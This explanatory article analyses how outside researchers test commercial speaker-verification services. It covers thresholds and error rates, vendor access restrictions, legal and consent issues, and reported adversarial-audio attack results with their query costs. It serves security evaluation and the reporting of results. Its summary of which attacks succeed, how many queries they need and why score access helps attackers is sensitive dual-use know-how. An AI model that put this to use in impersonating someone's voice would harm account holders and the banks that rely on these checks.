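# Testing commercial speaker-verification services from outside: what can be measured and how to report it

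## How a speaker-verification service works and what a tester sees of it

Speaker verification checks whether a voice sample comes from the enrolled person the speaker claims to be. Banks and call centres use it to check callers and to approve transactions in apps, often so that customers can skip security questions. They generally buy it from a vendor as a closed service that takes in audio and returns a similarity score or a verdict. Outside researchers have reported high success rates in attacks on such services. How much anyone can infer about a real bank from those rates depends on which parts of the system the researchers reached and on settings they usually could not see.

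### From a phone call to a score

Amazon Connect Voice ID is a good example because Amazon Web Services (AWS) documented its response field by field, although the company closed the service in May 2026. According to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*, a first-time caller proves her identity to an agent, for example with a passcode sent by text message. In the next step, called enrolment, the service records 30 seconds of her speech, not counting silence, and computes and stores a template of her voice, called a "voiceprint". When she calls again, the service takes 10 seconds of speech by default, computes a new voiceprint and compares the two.

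AWS does not explain how it turns audio into a voiceprint. Most published systems follow the outline that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give in *QFA2SR*. Software first converts the waveform into acoustic features, such as a spectrogram, which record how the sound's energy is distributed across frequencies over time. A trained model then maps the features to an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length, however long the recording. The model is trained to produce similar embeddings for recordings of the same person and different ones for recordings of different people. A review, *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026), divides the models into older statistical ones, which produce "i-vectors", and neural networks such as x-vector and ECAPA-TDNN. Trained versions of both networks are freely available. An open model studied in place of a closed service is called a surrogate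 model.

Let f stand for the model and x₁ to xₙ for the enrolment recordings. A simple template, which *CBW* (2025) describes in a study of watermarks for speech datasets, is the average embedding:

v = [f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)] / n

For a new sample x, the service computes a similarity score. One common choice, which *Enkidu* (2025) uses in work on protecting voices from cloning, is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

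s(x, v) = f(x) · v / (‖f(x)‖ ‖v‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, and it falls as they diverge. Commercial services use their own scales, 0 to 100 at Amazon and 0 to 1 at Microsoft. A tester has no basis for treating a 90 from Amazon as equivalent to a 0.9 from Microsoft.

### The threshold and the two errors

The decision is a single comparison with a decision threshold θ:

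accept x if s(x, v) ≥ θ; otherwise reject x

The service can then make two kinds of error, and each has its own rate:

false acceptance rate(θ) = other people's samples with s ≥ θ, divided by all samples from other people

false rejection rate(θ) = the enrolled person's samples with s < θ, divided by all samples from the enrolled person

These invented scores illustrate the trade-off. Ten samples from the enrolled person score 97, 95, 93, 91, 88, 86, 82, 77, 71 and 58. Ten strangers, speaking normally, score 84, 73, 66, 59, 52, 45, 38, 30, 22 and 15. Ten synthetic clips that imitate the enrolled person score 94, 92, 89, 87, 83, 79, 75, 68, 61 and 50.

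| Threshold | False acceptances (strangers) | False rejections (enrolled person) | Synthetic clips accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 72 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 80 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 90 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

At a threshold of 72 the two error rates coincide, so the equal error rate of this toy system is 20%.

The strangers in the table are zero-effort impostors, people who speak normally without trying to imitate anyone. Vendors' false acceptance rates normally refer to them, so attacks need a separate count. *a-DCF* (Shim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) sorts test samples into three classes: the enrolled person, zero-effort impostors and spoofs. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that the service accepts. A report has to state the unit, because "80% success" could refer to clips, to speakers for whom at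 least one clip got through, or to login sessions with several tries each. In the table, a threshold of 90 stops every stranger but still lets through two synthetic clips. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) restrict biometrics partly because the false match rate does not account for active impersonation. They require a rate of one in 10,000 or better against zero-effort impostors and rule out voice comparison altogether.

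The vendor Veridas publishes error rates for its own engine in its *Voice Biometry Performance Report*, and they show the same trade-off on a finer scale. On telephone audio, with ten seconds of speech for enrolment and ten for verification, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 cuts false acceptance from 5.00% to 0.12% but increases false rejection from 1.96% to 6.54%. With only three seconds for each, false rejection at 0.95 is 28.59%. Error rates also depend on the channel. At a threshold of 0.90, false acceptance is 0.35% on telephone audio and 0.54% on lossless audio. Veridas gives no comparable figures for spoofed speech and says only that its detector works against "all kinds of expected attacks".

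Academic papers tend to quote the equal error rate, which is a poor guide to how a deployed system performs. In *Beyond ROC-AUC*, Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026) scored two open models on about 1.3 million pairs of recordings. The equal error rate was 0.9% for ECAPA-TDNN and 8.4% for x-vector. At a stricter threshold, where only one stranger's sample in 1,000 is accepted, ECAPA-TDNN rejected 5.1% of genuine pairs and x-vector rejected 54.7%. The x-vector model would be unusable in a call centre at that setting, which is hard to tell from its equal error rate.

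Ahmed and Imtiaz also note that ISO/IEC 19795-1, the international standard for biometric testing, distinguishes two pairs of error rates. False match and false non-match rates describe comparisons between samples, while false acceptance and false rejection rates describe the whole system, including people who cannot enrol and recordings the system cannot use. Many authors treat the two pairs as synonyms. A tester who drops unusable recordings from the count will get a different rate from one who counts them as rejections.

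### The vendor's model and the bank's settings

The vendor trains the model and sets a default threshold, which the customer (the bank or call centre) can keep or change. According to AWS's *Flow block in Connect Customer*, a caller passes if the score is at least 90 or at least the customer's own threshold. Microsoft's speaker recognition service, retired in 2025, had a default of 0.5. Microsoft's *Characteristics and limitations of Speaker Recognition* describes this as a compromise between security and convenience, and advises customers to tune it on their own recordings, starting with perhaps 50 speakers and 20 trials each. It suggests a higher threshold for customer identity checks.

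Customers have to tune the threshold by experiment because a commercial score, such as Amazon's score from 0 to 100, has no fixed meaning from which to calculate one. In the speaker recognition evaluation that NIST (2024) planned for research systems, the score is the natural logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of the recording if the target person is speaking divided by its probability if the target is absent. This definition lets a tester calculate the threshold. For example, if one trial in 100 is genuine and both kinds of error are equally serious, the threshold is ln 99, or about 4.6.

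The customer also decides what a caller can do after passing. One bank may let an accepted caller move money, while another may still ask for a PIN.

### Verification and identification

"Speaker recognition" is an umbrella term, and several studies of commercial "speaker recognition" services tested something other than verification. In open-set identification, the service holds templates v₁ to vₙ for a group of people and answers two questions at once: is this any of them, and if so, which? Chen and colleagues give the rule, which in the notation above is:

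D(x) = the speaker i with the highest s(x, vᵢ), if that score is ≥ θ; otherwise "impostor"

Verification is the special case with one enrolled speaker. Microsoft offered both tasks, with up to 50 candidates in an identification request.

Success rates for identification and verification are not interchangeable. Suppose a stranger has a 1% chance of matching any single template and the chances are independent (real ones are not quite). Against 50 templates, the chance of matching at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. An "untargeted" attack benefits from this higher chance because it succeeds if the service names anyone in the group. A "targeted" attack is harder than an attack on verification because the sample must clear the threshold and also match the target better than it matches anyone else in the group. Chen and colleagues attacked both identification and verification, so anyone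 using a figure from their paper has to check which task it belongs to.

### What the caller has to say

Text-dependent verification uses the same phrase at enrolment and at every login. Text-independent verification accepts any speech but needs longer recordings than text-dependent verification. Text-prompted verification prompts the speaker with a new random phrase each time.

The phrase can also decide the outcome. According to Microsoft's documentation, its text-dependent service based the similarity score on the voice alone but returned "Accept" only if speech recognition also found the right passphrase. A clip with the wrong phrase could score 0.8 against a threshold of 0.5 and still come back as "Reject". Other designs merge the two checks. *Text-dependent Speaker Verification (TdSV) Challenge 2024* (2024), an evaluation plan for a research competition, required systems to return one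 score that covered both speaker and phrase.

Researchers disagree about how well text-independent systems resist replay, in which an attacker plays a recording of the real person. Kassis and Hengartner, in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, class text-independent systems with text-prompted ones as the more robust designs. Chen and colleagues describe replay as an attack used mainly against text-independent systems, because an attacker's recordings seldom contain a required phrase. Chen and colleagues seem right about a system that accepts any speech, since the protection comes from an unpredictable prompt and a check that the caller spoke it.

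### The rest of the login

A strict voice login has more parts than the verifier. A spoofing countermeasure is a separate detector that tries to reject synthetic, converted or replayed speech. A speech-to-text system checks the words. Kassis and Hengartner write the condition for a successful attempt as a conjunction, which in plain notation is:

pass = verifier accepts AND countermeasure accepts AND transcript matches the prompt

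The service also limits attempts. NIST permits at most five consecutive failures for the biometrics it does allow, or ten if the system has a qualifying spoof detector, before delays of at least 30 seconds begin.

Under an AND rule, each extra check can only lower the attack success rate and raise the false rejection rate, since countermeasures also reject some real customers. A clip that passes the verifier has therefore met only one of several conditions for acceptance. Some newer systems, as Shim and colleagues note, instead combine voice matching and spoof detection into one score, so a tester cannot tell which of the two caused a rejection.

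Commercial products did not always include the full chain. Microsoft stated that its interfaces were not meant to tell a live speaker from a recording. Amazon added spoofing detection to its service in September 2022 (AWS, *Amazon Connect Voice ID now detects fraud risk from voice spoofing*, 2022), but only customers who had switched on fraud detection received a spoofing score. The service reported authentication and fraud risk separately, so a caller could pass authentication and carry a high fraud risk in the same call. The customer's call flow determined what happened next.

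### Three levels of access

With *score access*, the tester sends audio and receives the similarity score, and can later use saved scores to calculate the results at any other threshold. *Decision access* gives only accept or reject at the threshold in use at the time. With the least access, the tester plays audio to a phone or smart speaker and watches whether it responds. A failure could then be due to the verifier, another check, or the loudspeaker and the room.

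Amazon's service offered score access to anyone running it from their own AWS account. AWS's *evaluate-session* lists the response, and these fields matter most to a tester:

| Field | Values | Content |
|---|---|---|
| AcceptanceThreshold | 0–100 | The customer's threshold for this result |
| Score | 0–100 | Similarity score, present only with ACCEPT or REJECT |
| Decision (authentication) | ACCEPT, REJECT or one of five other codes | The verdict, or the reason for its absence |
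| RiskThreshold | 0–100 | The cut-off for fraud risk |
| RiskScore under VoiceSpoofingRisk | 0–100 | Estimated likelihood of a spoofed voice |

If no new audio has arrived and the threshold and claimed speaker are unchanged, the service returns its cached result, so asking again does not produce a second measurement. AWS's documentation is also inconsistent about risk scores equal to the threshold, which will occur because scores are whole numbers. One page classifies a call as high-risk when its score is *higher than* the threshold, the other when it *meets or exceeds* it.

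A person who phones a bank sees none of these fields. She learns whether she got through.

### What stays hidden at every level

Even a tester who can see scores lacks most of the information needed to explain a result, such as which recordings the vendor trained on and which architecture it chose. Amazon's response includes timestamps and result identifiers but no field for the model version, so two scores from different months may come from different models. Templates can change as well. Microsoft kept customers' enrolment audio so that it could extract the voice features again whenever it upgraded the algorithm.

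Preprocessing is only partly visible. Microsoft told customers to supply 16 kHz audio and explained that it counted only effective speech, so a 30-second file might contain 15 usable seconds. Customers could not see which seconds were kept or what else the software did to them. Other customers' settings are also hidden. A researcher with a personal account knows the threshold on that account but cannot look up the one a bank chose, whether the bank turned on spoofing detection, or how many failed calls it allows.

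## Who is allowed to test, and at what cost

To test a closed service from outside, a researcher needs an account with the vendor, or at least with a bank that uses the service. Vendor accounts have become much harder to get since Microsoft and Amazon shut down their services. One research team asked two smaller vendors for permission to test and got it from neither.

### How the large services closed

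Microsoft screened customers from the day of general release, 3 November 2021. Customers had to submit an intake form, and Microsoft granted access at its "sole discretion" after vetting (Adeogba, 2021, *Announcing General Availability of Speaker Recognition*). An early, undated version of Microsoft's *Limited Access to Speaker Recognition* was stricter. Only customers who worked directly with a Microsoft account team could apply, and they could use the service only for the purpose they selected at registration. A large university might have had an account team, but its researchers would still have needed Microsoft to accept an attack study as a use case. A later version, also undated, announced a pause on all new registrations, so newcomers had probably lost access some time before the service was retired on 30 September 2025.

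According to AWS's *Amazon Connect Monthly Newsletter* (2025), Amazon stopped accepting new sign-ups for Voice ID on 20 May 2025 but let existing customers continue until 20 May 2026. A laboratory that first learned of this from the June newsletter was too late to sign up.

Other large products were disappearing at about the same time. In *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*, Mitchell (2025) reported for the trade publication CX Today that Google removed all references to its Speaker ID product from its website in July 2025. By Mitchell's account, Nuance had 80 to 90% of the call-centre market when Microsoft bought it in 2022. Matt Smallman, a consultant, told Mitchell that Nuance's Gatekeeper product had not "officially" been on sale since July 2024, although companies were still buying and using it. Genesys (2024), a contact-centre software company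 that resold an older Nuance biometric product, set 9 August 2024 as the last day for new customers and 30 June 2026 as the end of support. A researcher probably cannot just order a copy of the engine that dominated the market, even if some banks still run it.

### Whether responsible-AI policies were the reason

In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that imitates an enrolled speaker using only similarity scores, without any recording of that person. They tested it on open models and wanted to try commercial services as well. By early 2025, they write, "major providers such as Azure and Amazon had enforced strict Responsible AI policies", and they chose not to get around the restrictions. They sought approval from Picovoice, which sells speech software that runs on the customer's own device, in June 2025, and from the Czech company Phonexia in January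 2026, but received it from neither. The paper does not record whether the companies refused, set conditions or never replied, so we cannot tell whether either has a policy against such tests.

The explanation fits Microsoft's registration rules, which the company explicitly tied to its "commitment to responsible AI". It fits the retirement less well, because Microsoft gave an end date but no reason, and planned to sell voice verification again within a year. Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), a message to customers dated 12 August, promised general availability of voice biometrics in the company's call-centre software on 15 September 2026. A message the next day described what appears to be the same feature as a public preview due on 31 August, so the exact launch plan is unclear. An administrator can switch the feature on for a whole organisation, and neither message mentions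 an application or vetting. Microsoft seems to have moved voice verification from a developer interface into a call-centre product, which is hard to reconcile with withdrawing the technology because of its risks.

The explanation fits Amazon poorly. It was still accepting new Voice ID customers in early 2025. Its newsletter gives no reason for the closure beyond "careful consideration", and it recommends a competing voice-authentication product from Pindrop, which Amazon lists on its own marketplace. A company that had come to see voice biometrics as irresponsible would be unlikely to do that. Amazon was also closing services unrelated to voice. It stopped sign-ups for Pinpoint, a marketing and messaging service, on the same day as those for Voice ID, and CRN's *AWS Ending Support For These 10 Services* lists IoT Events with the same final date of 20 May 2026. The Amazon page that Hwang and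 colleagues cite is about Transcribe, a transcription service that labels the speakers in a recording, and does not cover Voice ID.

Amazon's contract may still have restricted attack studies, but Voice ID was already closed to new customers by June 2025, when Hwang and colleagues approached Picovoice. They could not have gotten access to Voice ID, as they reported, but the reason they gave is probably wrong.

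Two consultants offer commercial explanations. Simon Marchand, quoted in Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, blamed too little investment in a technology that Amazon lacked the expertise to develop. Smallman thought that Amazon and Google had sold cheap, "good enough" products without the customisation, fraud watchlists or synthetic-speech detection that top-tier banks need. This is at least overstated for Amazon, since AWS documented both a fraud watchlist and the spoofing detector in Voice ID. Smallman also argued that the reputational risk of a successful attack grew as synthetic speech became harder to detect, and that this made it easier for both companies to leave. That argument is the closest to the safety motive that Hwang and colleagues had in mind, but it concerns the vendor's reputation more than a policy on research. Both men are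 outsiders, and neither account settles what Amazon's managers were thinking.

### What is still on sale

Picovoice's Eagle is the clearest remaining option for an outsider. The company's *Eagle Speaker Recognition* describes it as text-independent software that runs on the customer's own device, and notes that the Microsoft and Amazon services have left the market. Because Eagle runs locally, a tester can keep a copy of the version under test, but the results apply only to that product.

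Picovoice's pages describe different terms for free access. *Voice AI and LLMs* advertises a usage-limited "Forever-Free Plan" and a paid plan starting at $2,500 a month, billed annually at $30,000. Elsewhere, Picovoice describes a free trial, with no credit card required, for "enterprise developers and teams". The pages are undated and may reflect different pricing periods, so a research group should get written confirmation of its allowance from Picovoice before designing a study around free access.

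Mitchell's 2025 survey of the market names several other suppliers, of which Pindrop is the most prominent. Daon and Veridas sell voice biometrics as part of broader identity products, Auraya and ValidSoft are smaller specialists, and Phonexia works in public safety and national security. An individual cannot necessarily open an account with these suppliers, as the request to Phonexia illustrates. Some contact-centre companies resell another firm's engine. Talkdesk, for example, sells one under its own name, so even a paying customer may not know whose model produced a score.

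After a move to a new supplier, testers also cannot repeat their old measurements, because the new scores come from a different model. This is true even if customers can transfer their enrolments. AWS told customers that they could not transfer Voice ID enrolments to Pindrop and would have to enrol callers again. Biometric Update, however, reported that customers could migrate their biometric reference data, in an article it updated to clarify this point. The two accounts may describe different things, since Amazon stored audio as well as voiceprints and a new supplier could perhaps build new templates from the recordings.

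### What a query limit does to a study

A vendor can let researchers test its service and still make a large study impractical through query limits and fees. *QFA2SR* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the limits on a speaker-recognition interface from the Chinese company Jingdong: two queries a second, 500 queries a day and a price of 500 RMB per 1,000 queries. At two queries a second, a tester uses up the daily allowance in just over four minutes.

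Hwang and colleagues' single-shot method used 50 scores for each target recording. Their iterative method needed about 300 on average when they set the threshold at the equal error rate, and an older approach, which searches directly among raw waveforms, needed about 6,300. They ran the last two on 100 target recordings each. The table applies Jingdong's limits to these query counts.

| Queries per target | One target | 100 targets |
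|---|---|---|
| 50 | Less than a day, 25 RMB | 10 days, 2,500 RMB |
| 300 | Less than a day, 150 RMB | 60 days, 15,000 RMB |
| 6,300 | 13 days, 3,150 RMB | 1,260 days, 315,000 RMB |

These figures are only illustrative because the query counts come from open models, and testing a commercial service might take more queries. A stricter threshold alone raised the count from 300 to about 800. In the first two rows, time is a bigger obstacle than money. Many research groups could afford 15,000 RMB, but the vendor could update the model during a 60-day test. The older method would take almost three and a half years.

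The daily cap also slows researchers measuring the risk far more than it slows a single attack. Someone who wants to imitate one person needs to succeed against only one target, and the two newer methods fit within a single day's allowance. A researcher who wants to measure a success rate has to repeat the attempt on many targets.

### Contracts, computer-misuse law and consent

A tester who has an account still has to read the contract. Picovoice's *Frequently Asked Questions* allows research use, within the plan's limits and subject to the terms. Picovoice's *Terms of Use* forbids reverse engineering and any use of the service to research and develop competing products, and describes any licence it grants as revocable. An ordinary accuracy test, in which the tester submits recordings and notes the scores, would not normally count as reverse engineering. The method of Hwang and colleagues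 is closer to reverse engineering, since its single-shot version uses the scores to estimate the numbers in the enrolled person's template. A team that tests a verifier to build and sell a better one could breach the ban on competing products.

Contracts for business software sometimes also forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's approval. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database benchmarks angered Oracle in the 1980s. A tester who agrees to one may be allowed to run a study but not to publish the results. For an attack study, a useful written permission names the kinds of test, the accounts and the dates, and lets the researchers publish without a veto. General permission for "research" leaves too much room for argument afterwards.

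Breaking a contract normally risks a closed account or a civil claim. Criminal liability in the US depends mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or in a way that exceeds it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorisation when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. Using permitted access for an improper purpose is not enough. The Court left open whether a contract can put part of a system off limits without any technical barrier.

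In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. It defined this as access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, designed to avoid harm and with the results used primarily to improve security or safety. The policy helps a researcher who sends synthetic clips of a volunteer's voice to a test account, but it guides only federal prosecutors. It does not prevent a state prosecution or a lawsuit by the company, and it has no force outside the United States.

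A volunteer can agree to let a researcher imitate her voice on a call to her bank, but her consent may not be enough, because the bank also has a say in who may use its system. The bank could treat a successful test as unauthorised access to her account. Written permission from the bank is the safest option, although asking for it may alert the bank's staff to the test.

Biometric privacy laws add duties towards the people whose voices a study uses. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act covers voiceprints. Before collecting one, a private organisation must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. People can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. Under a 2024 amendment, a person can recover only once for repeated collection of the same identifier by the same method. The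 EU's General Data Protection Regulation puts biometric data used to identify someone uniquely in a special category, which can be processed only with explicit consent or under another listed exception. One such exception covers scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law.

Public speech datasets do not remove this problem. Hwang and colleagues used VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech from online videos, and processed it with open models. If they had enrolled the same recordings in a commercial service, they would have given a company material for voiceprints of people who had never agreed to that. Microsoft's enrolment rules made this difficult because, at launch, every speaker had to say an activation phrase from a fixed list, which most archive recordings would not contain. Amazon allowed customers to enrol callers in batches from stored recordings, but only callers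 who had already consented to biometrics. A study with recruited volunteers is slower and has fewer speakers, but researchers can get consent for the attack as well as the voiceprint.

### The case for gating and the case for a right to test

Microsoft made the most explicit case for restricting access. Adeogba justified the limits as a way to protect "the rights of individuals and society", and the activation phrase as a way to avoid enrolling people without their knowledge. Both concerns are reasonable. A person whose voiceprint leaks cannot change her voice as she would a password, and an interface that accepts any recording could help someone track a speaker across calls. Vetting also gives the vendor a name to contact and an account to close if a customer misuses the service.

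Hwang and colleagues' work further supports gating, although they wanted access themselves. Their attack works because a system returns detailed scores, and they conclude that exposing scores is a serious security risk. They also withheld their trained attack models and released only a minimal version of the code. But the attack needs scores against the *victim's* template, while an ordinary developer account provides scores against people the developer has enrolled. Closing developer accounts therefore wouldn't stop a bank's app from leaking scores for the bank's customers.

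In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which deals mainly with generative AI, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that rules against misuse also deter people who test systems in the public interest, because good-faith testers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. They asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend these researchers. They also suggested that universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies, since companies have an interest in choosing friendly testers.

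Their argument carries over fairly well to speaker verification. Picovoice advertises an equal error rate of 0.18% for Eagle, against 0.49% for the open toolkit SpeechBrain. Customers have an interest in having someone else check such numbers and measure how well attacks work. Restrictions on testing also stop researchers who respect them but not criminals, who would not ask for permission. Hwang and colleagues asked for permission, did not get it and published no commercial results, so they had to use open models to infer how commercial services would perform.

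In practice, the two sides disagree over whether a vendor can tell a tester from an attacker who claims to be one. Good behaviour during the first hundred queries proves little, since both may send the same audio. Registration can solve much of this problem if it covers the researchers' identity, their volunteers' consent and the accounts they will use. The privacy and security objections are weak when every enrolled voice belongs to a consenting volunteer and the account cannot reach anyone else's template. A vendor that still refuses under those conditions is mainly protecting itself from an unwelcome result. The case for restricting access is much stronger for tests on real customers' accounts, because a mistake could expose someone who never agreed to take part.

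## Tests that return a similarity score or a decision

Before the large services closed, a few research teams enrolled speakers in them and measured how often the services accepted attack clips. Chen and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They attacked Microsoft's Azure service and three Chinese ones, from TalentedSoft, iFlytek and Jingdong, as well as three voice assistants. On Azure, 89.6% of their clips passed as the speaker they were meant to imitate. But the researchers themselves chose the threshold for a pass on three of the four services, where neither the vendor nor a customer had set one.

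One attack starts from a real recording of someone other than the target and adds faint noise that raises the similarity score for the target. The attacker needs several open models and recordings of the target, but does not need to contact the service until the clip is finished. The clip does not sound like the target to human listeners. In a test with 126 participants, only 20% of answers judged such a clip and the target's real voice to be the same speaker.

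### Where the thresholds came from

According to Chen and colleagues, the interfaces of Azure, TalentedSoft and iFlytek returned scores, and developers had to make the decision. The team therefore needed a threshold for each service to count successes. For identification, they enrolled ten speakers from LibriSpeech, a public collection of English audiobook readings, and submitted genuine speech from those ten and ordinary speech from other people. They set the threshold where the rates of false acceptance and false rejection were equal. For verification on Azure, they used five speakers who read set phrases.

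| Service and task | Threshold | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, verification | 0.49 | 0.72% |
| Azure, identification | 0.53 | 1.6% |
| TalentedSoft, identification | 0.19 | 5.1% |
| iFlytek, identification | 0.64 | 14% |

Azure's two thresholds are close to Microsoft's default of 0.5, so the attack would probably have worked about as well against a customer who had kept the default. It would have worked less well against a bank that had followed Microsoft's advice and raised the threshold. A false acceptance rate of 0.72% is 72 times NIST's limit for the biometrics it allows.

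The iFlytek threshold is much less realistic. At 0.64, the service rejected 14% of genuine samples and accepted 14% of impostor samples as one of the ten enrolled people. A bank would probably not accept either error rate. iFlytek may well do better on its customers' recordings, since it is a Chinese company and the test used English audiobooks. But those recordings would also need a different threshold, and nobody knows what the attack rate would be at that threshold.

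### Identification: three services, one threshold each

Chen and colleagues ran each identification test in two ways. In the "same" condition, they gave their open models the same recordings they had used to enrol the target in the service. In the "different" condition, they used other recordings of the target. The table gives the share of clips that succeeded.

| Service | Chosen speaker, same recordings | Chosen speaker, different recordings | Any enrolled speaker, same recordings | Any enrolled speaker, different recordings |
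|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 89.6% | 82.8% | 99.49% | 92.39% |
| TalentedSoft | 40.1% | 27.4% | 55% | 39.6% |
| iFlytek | 46.1% | 39.5% | 70% | 68% |

The "different" columns are the better guide to a real attack, because a criminal can find a target's videos online far more easily than the recording of her enrolment call. Using these columns lowers the main figure by about seven percentage points for Azure and almost 13 for TalentedSoft.

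These rates should be compared with how often iFlytek accepts a stranger without an attack. It wrongly matches a stranger to one of the ten enrolled people 14% of the time, compared with 68% for an attack that may match anyone. If those errors are spread evenly, a stranger would match one particular target about 1.4% of the time, compared with 39.5% for clips aimed at that target. The targeted attack succeeds less often, but its success rate is about 28 times the stranger's rate, compared with about 5 times for the untargeted attack.

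The researchers also used the impostor recordings to make the attack clips, so some of the recordings could have passed without any added noise. The researchers probably removed those, because two weaker attacks in the same comparison scored 0% on iFlytek.

Azure made the fewest errors on ordinary speech but was the easiest to attack. The choice of threshold does not explain this. iFlytek would have needed a higher threshold to accept only 1.6% of strangers, as Azure did. Raising the threshold cannot increase the number of finished clips that pass, so the gap between the two services would have stayed the same or grown.

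Chen and colleagues reported the weakness to all the vendors. iFlytek rated it a moderate risk and paid a bounty of 1,000 RMB, and TalentedSoft replied that it would develop a plan to fix it. The rates describe the services before any fix.

### Clips, speakers and tries

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues instead allowed several tries per target speaker and counted the attack as a success if at least one clip was accepted. With the same enrolment recordings, the attack reached 100% success within one try on Azure, 11 on iFlytek and 14 on TalentedSoft. Both 40.1% and 100% are therefore correct success rates for the same attack on TalentedSoft.

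The two figures differ in more than their unit. The team ranked its clips by their scores on the open models and sent the most promising to the services first. The 100% also covers only ten speakers. On Azure, 89.6% of clips passed, so if the team had picked one clip at random for each of the ten speakers, all ten would have passed about a third of the time. The 100% is therefore weak evidence that the ranking helped.

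The results for the other two services are odder. If every clip has the same independent chance p of passing, the chance of imitating a given speaker within k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.401, as on TalentedSoft, the attack would more likely than not have succeeded against all ten speakers within six tries, and the chance of needing 14 or more is about 1%. On iFlytek, five tries should usually have been enough, and the chance of needing 11 or more is about 2%. The ranking should have made both numbers even smaller. The most likely explanation is that some speakers were much harder to imitate than others. In that case, a breakdown by speaker would describe the risk to a particular customer better than either 40.1% or 100%, neither of which does so.

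### Verification on Azure and Jingdong

Banks mostly use verification, and Chen and colleagues compared two verification services. Both tests were text-dependent. Five target speakers enrolled with ten phrases from Azure's list, such as "My voice is my passport verify me". The attackers had recordings of the targets saying other sentences but not these phrases, so they added their noise to recordings of other people saying the phrases.

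On Azure, 61.86% of clips scored above the researchers' threshold of 0.49. On Jingdong, which returned only a decision, 66% passed the vendor's own threshold, at which the service's two error rates on ordinary speech were 0.5% and zero. The percentages are similar, but the vendor's threshold makes the Jingdong result more realistic, at least for a customer who uses the service as supplied. The Jingdong result is also less informative, because without scores nobody can tell whether the accepted clips passed narrowly or easily, or how many would pass a slightly stricter threshold.

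Azure's separate check of the words would probably have stopped few of the clips that scored above 0.49, because Chen and colleagues found that the noise they added rarely altered the words.

Within four tries, the success rate rose to 100% on Azure and 96% on Jingdong. If each try succeeded independently at the per-clip rate, four tries would give 98% and 99%, so the extra tries can account for the whole increase. NIST's limit of five consecutive failures would still have allowed all four tries.

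The 96% is probably a share of speaker-phrase pairs, although Chen and colleagues define it as the share of target speakers whom they imitated successfully. With five speakers, that share could only be a multiple of 20%. Five speakers with ten phrases each make 50 pairs, and 48 out of 50 is exactly 96%. The difference matters because 50 pairs sound like a much larger sample than five people, but the ten results for each person all depend on the same voice.

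### The same attack at two thresholds

The team could have used the Azure scores to calculate the success rate at any threshold, but their tables of commercial results give one rate per setting. An experiment by Hwang and colleagues on an open model gives an idea of how much the rate can depend on the threshold. They tested the single-shot version of their attack, which produces one finished clip, against a network trained on Chinese speech, using English test recordings.

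At a threshold of 0.4246, where the model's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates were both 7.73%, the attack succeeded 60.24% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.6484, with the same model, attack and recordings, reduced the success rate to 0.06%. But the model then rejected 60.26% of genuine samples, which would make it unusable for logins.

The stricter threshold came from a standard cost calculation, which assumes that one trial in 100 is genuine and that both kinds of error are equally serious. In its usual scaled form, the cost is:

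cost(θ) = false rejection rate(θ) + 99 × false acceptance rate(θ)

Hwang and colleagues report a minimum cost of 0.6428. False rejections account for 0.6026, leaving 0.0402 for false acceptances. Dividing that remainder by 99 gives a false acceptance rate of about 0.04%. (The formula printed in their appendix swaps the two weights, but in that form the minimum could never exceed 0.01, so they must have used the usual formula.) At the stricter threshold, then, the attack's 0.06% success rate was barely higher than the rate for strangers who made no effort to imitate the speaker.

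The team points out that the language mismatch makes this an extreme case. Their tests on five other open models, without that mismatch, are a better guide. At the equal-error threshold, the single-shot attack succeeded 62% to 92% of the time. At the stricter lowest-cost threshold, it still succeeded 17% to 60% of the time, and the published costs imply that none of the five models rejected more than about 14% of genuine samples there.

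The models also ranked differently at the stricter threshold. NVIDIA's TitaNet-L was easier to attack than SimAMResNet100 at the equal-error threshold (68.46% against 62.23%) but harder at the stricter one (17.03% against 19.86%). A tester who compares vendors at a single threshold could therefore choose the wrong one as safer.

All of this applies to finished clips. The iterative version of the attack, in which the attacker receives a new score after each attempt, succeeded against every target at both thresholds but needed more queries at the stricter one. If a service keeps returning scores, a higher threshold mainly delays the attacker.

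### FakeBob and Occam

Two papers from 2021 had already reported attacks with 100% success on commercial services. Both attacks used the service's answers to build each clip. FakeBob, which Guangke Chen developed with a partly different team, used similarity scores. Its targets included TalentedSoft, and Chen and colleagues count roughly 2,500 queries per clip. Occam, by Baolin Zheng and colleagues, needed only decisions, so it could be used on Jingdong as well as Azure. However, it needed roughly 10,000 queries per clip, which would take 20 days under Jingdong's cap of 500 queries a day.

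The later papers report different query counts for FakeBob. Hwang and colleagues list 10,000 or more queries for verification. When they reran the attack on five open models, it used between about 11,600 and 14,200 queries and succeeded in 29 to 43 of 50 trials, depending on the model. The task, the models and the permitted amount of noise can all change the count, so the figures of 2,500 queries and 100% success describe particular tests rather than the attack in general.

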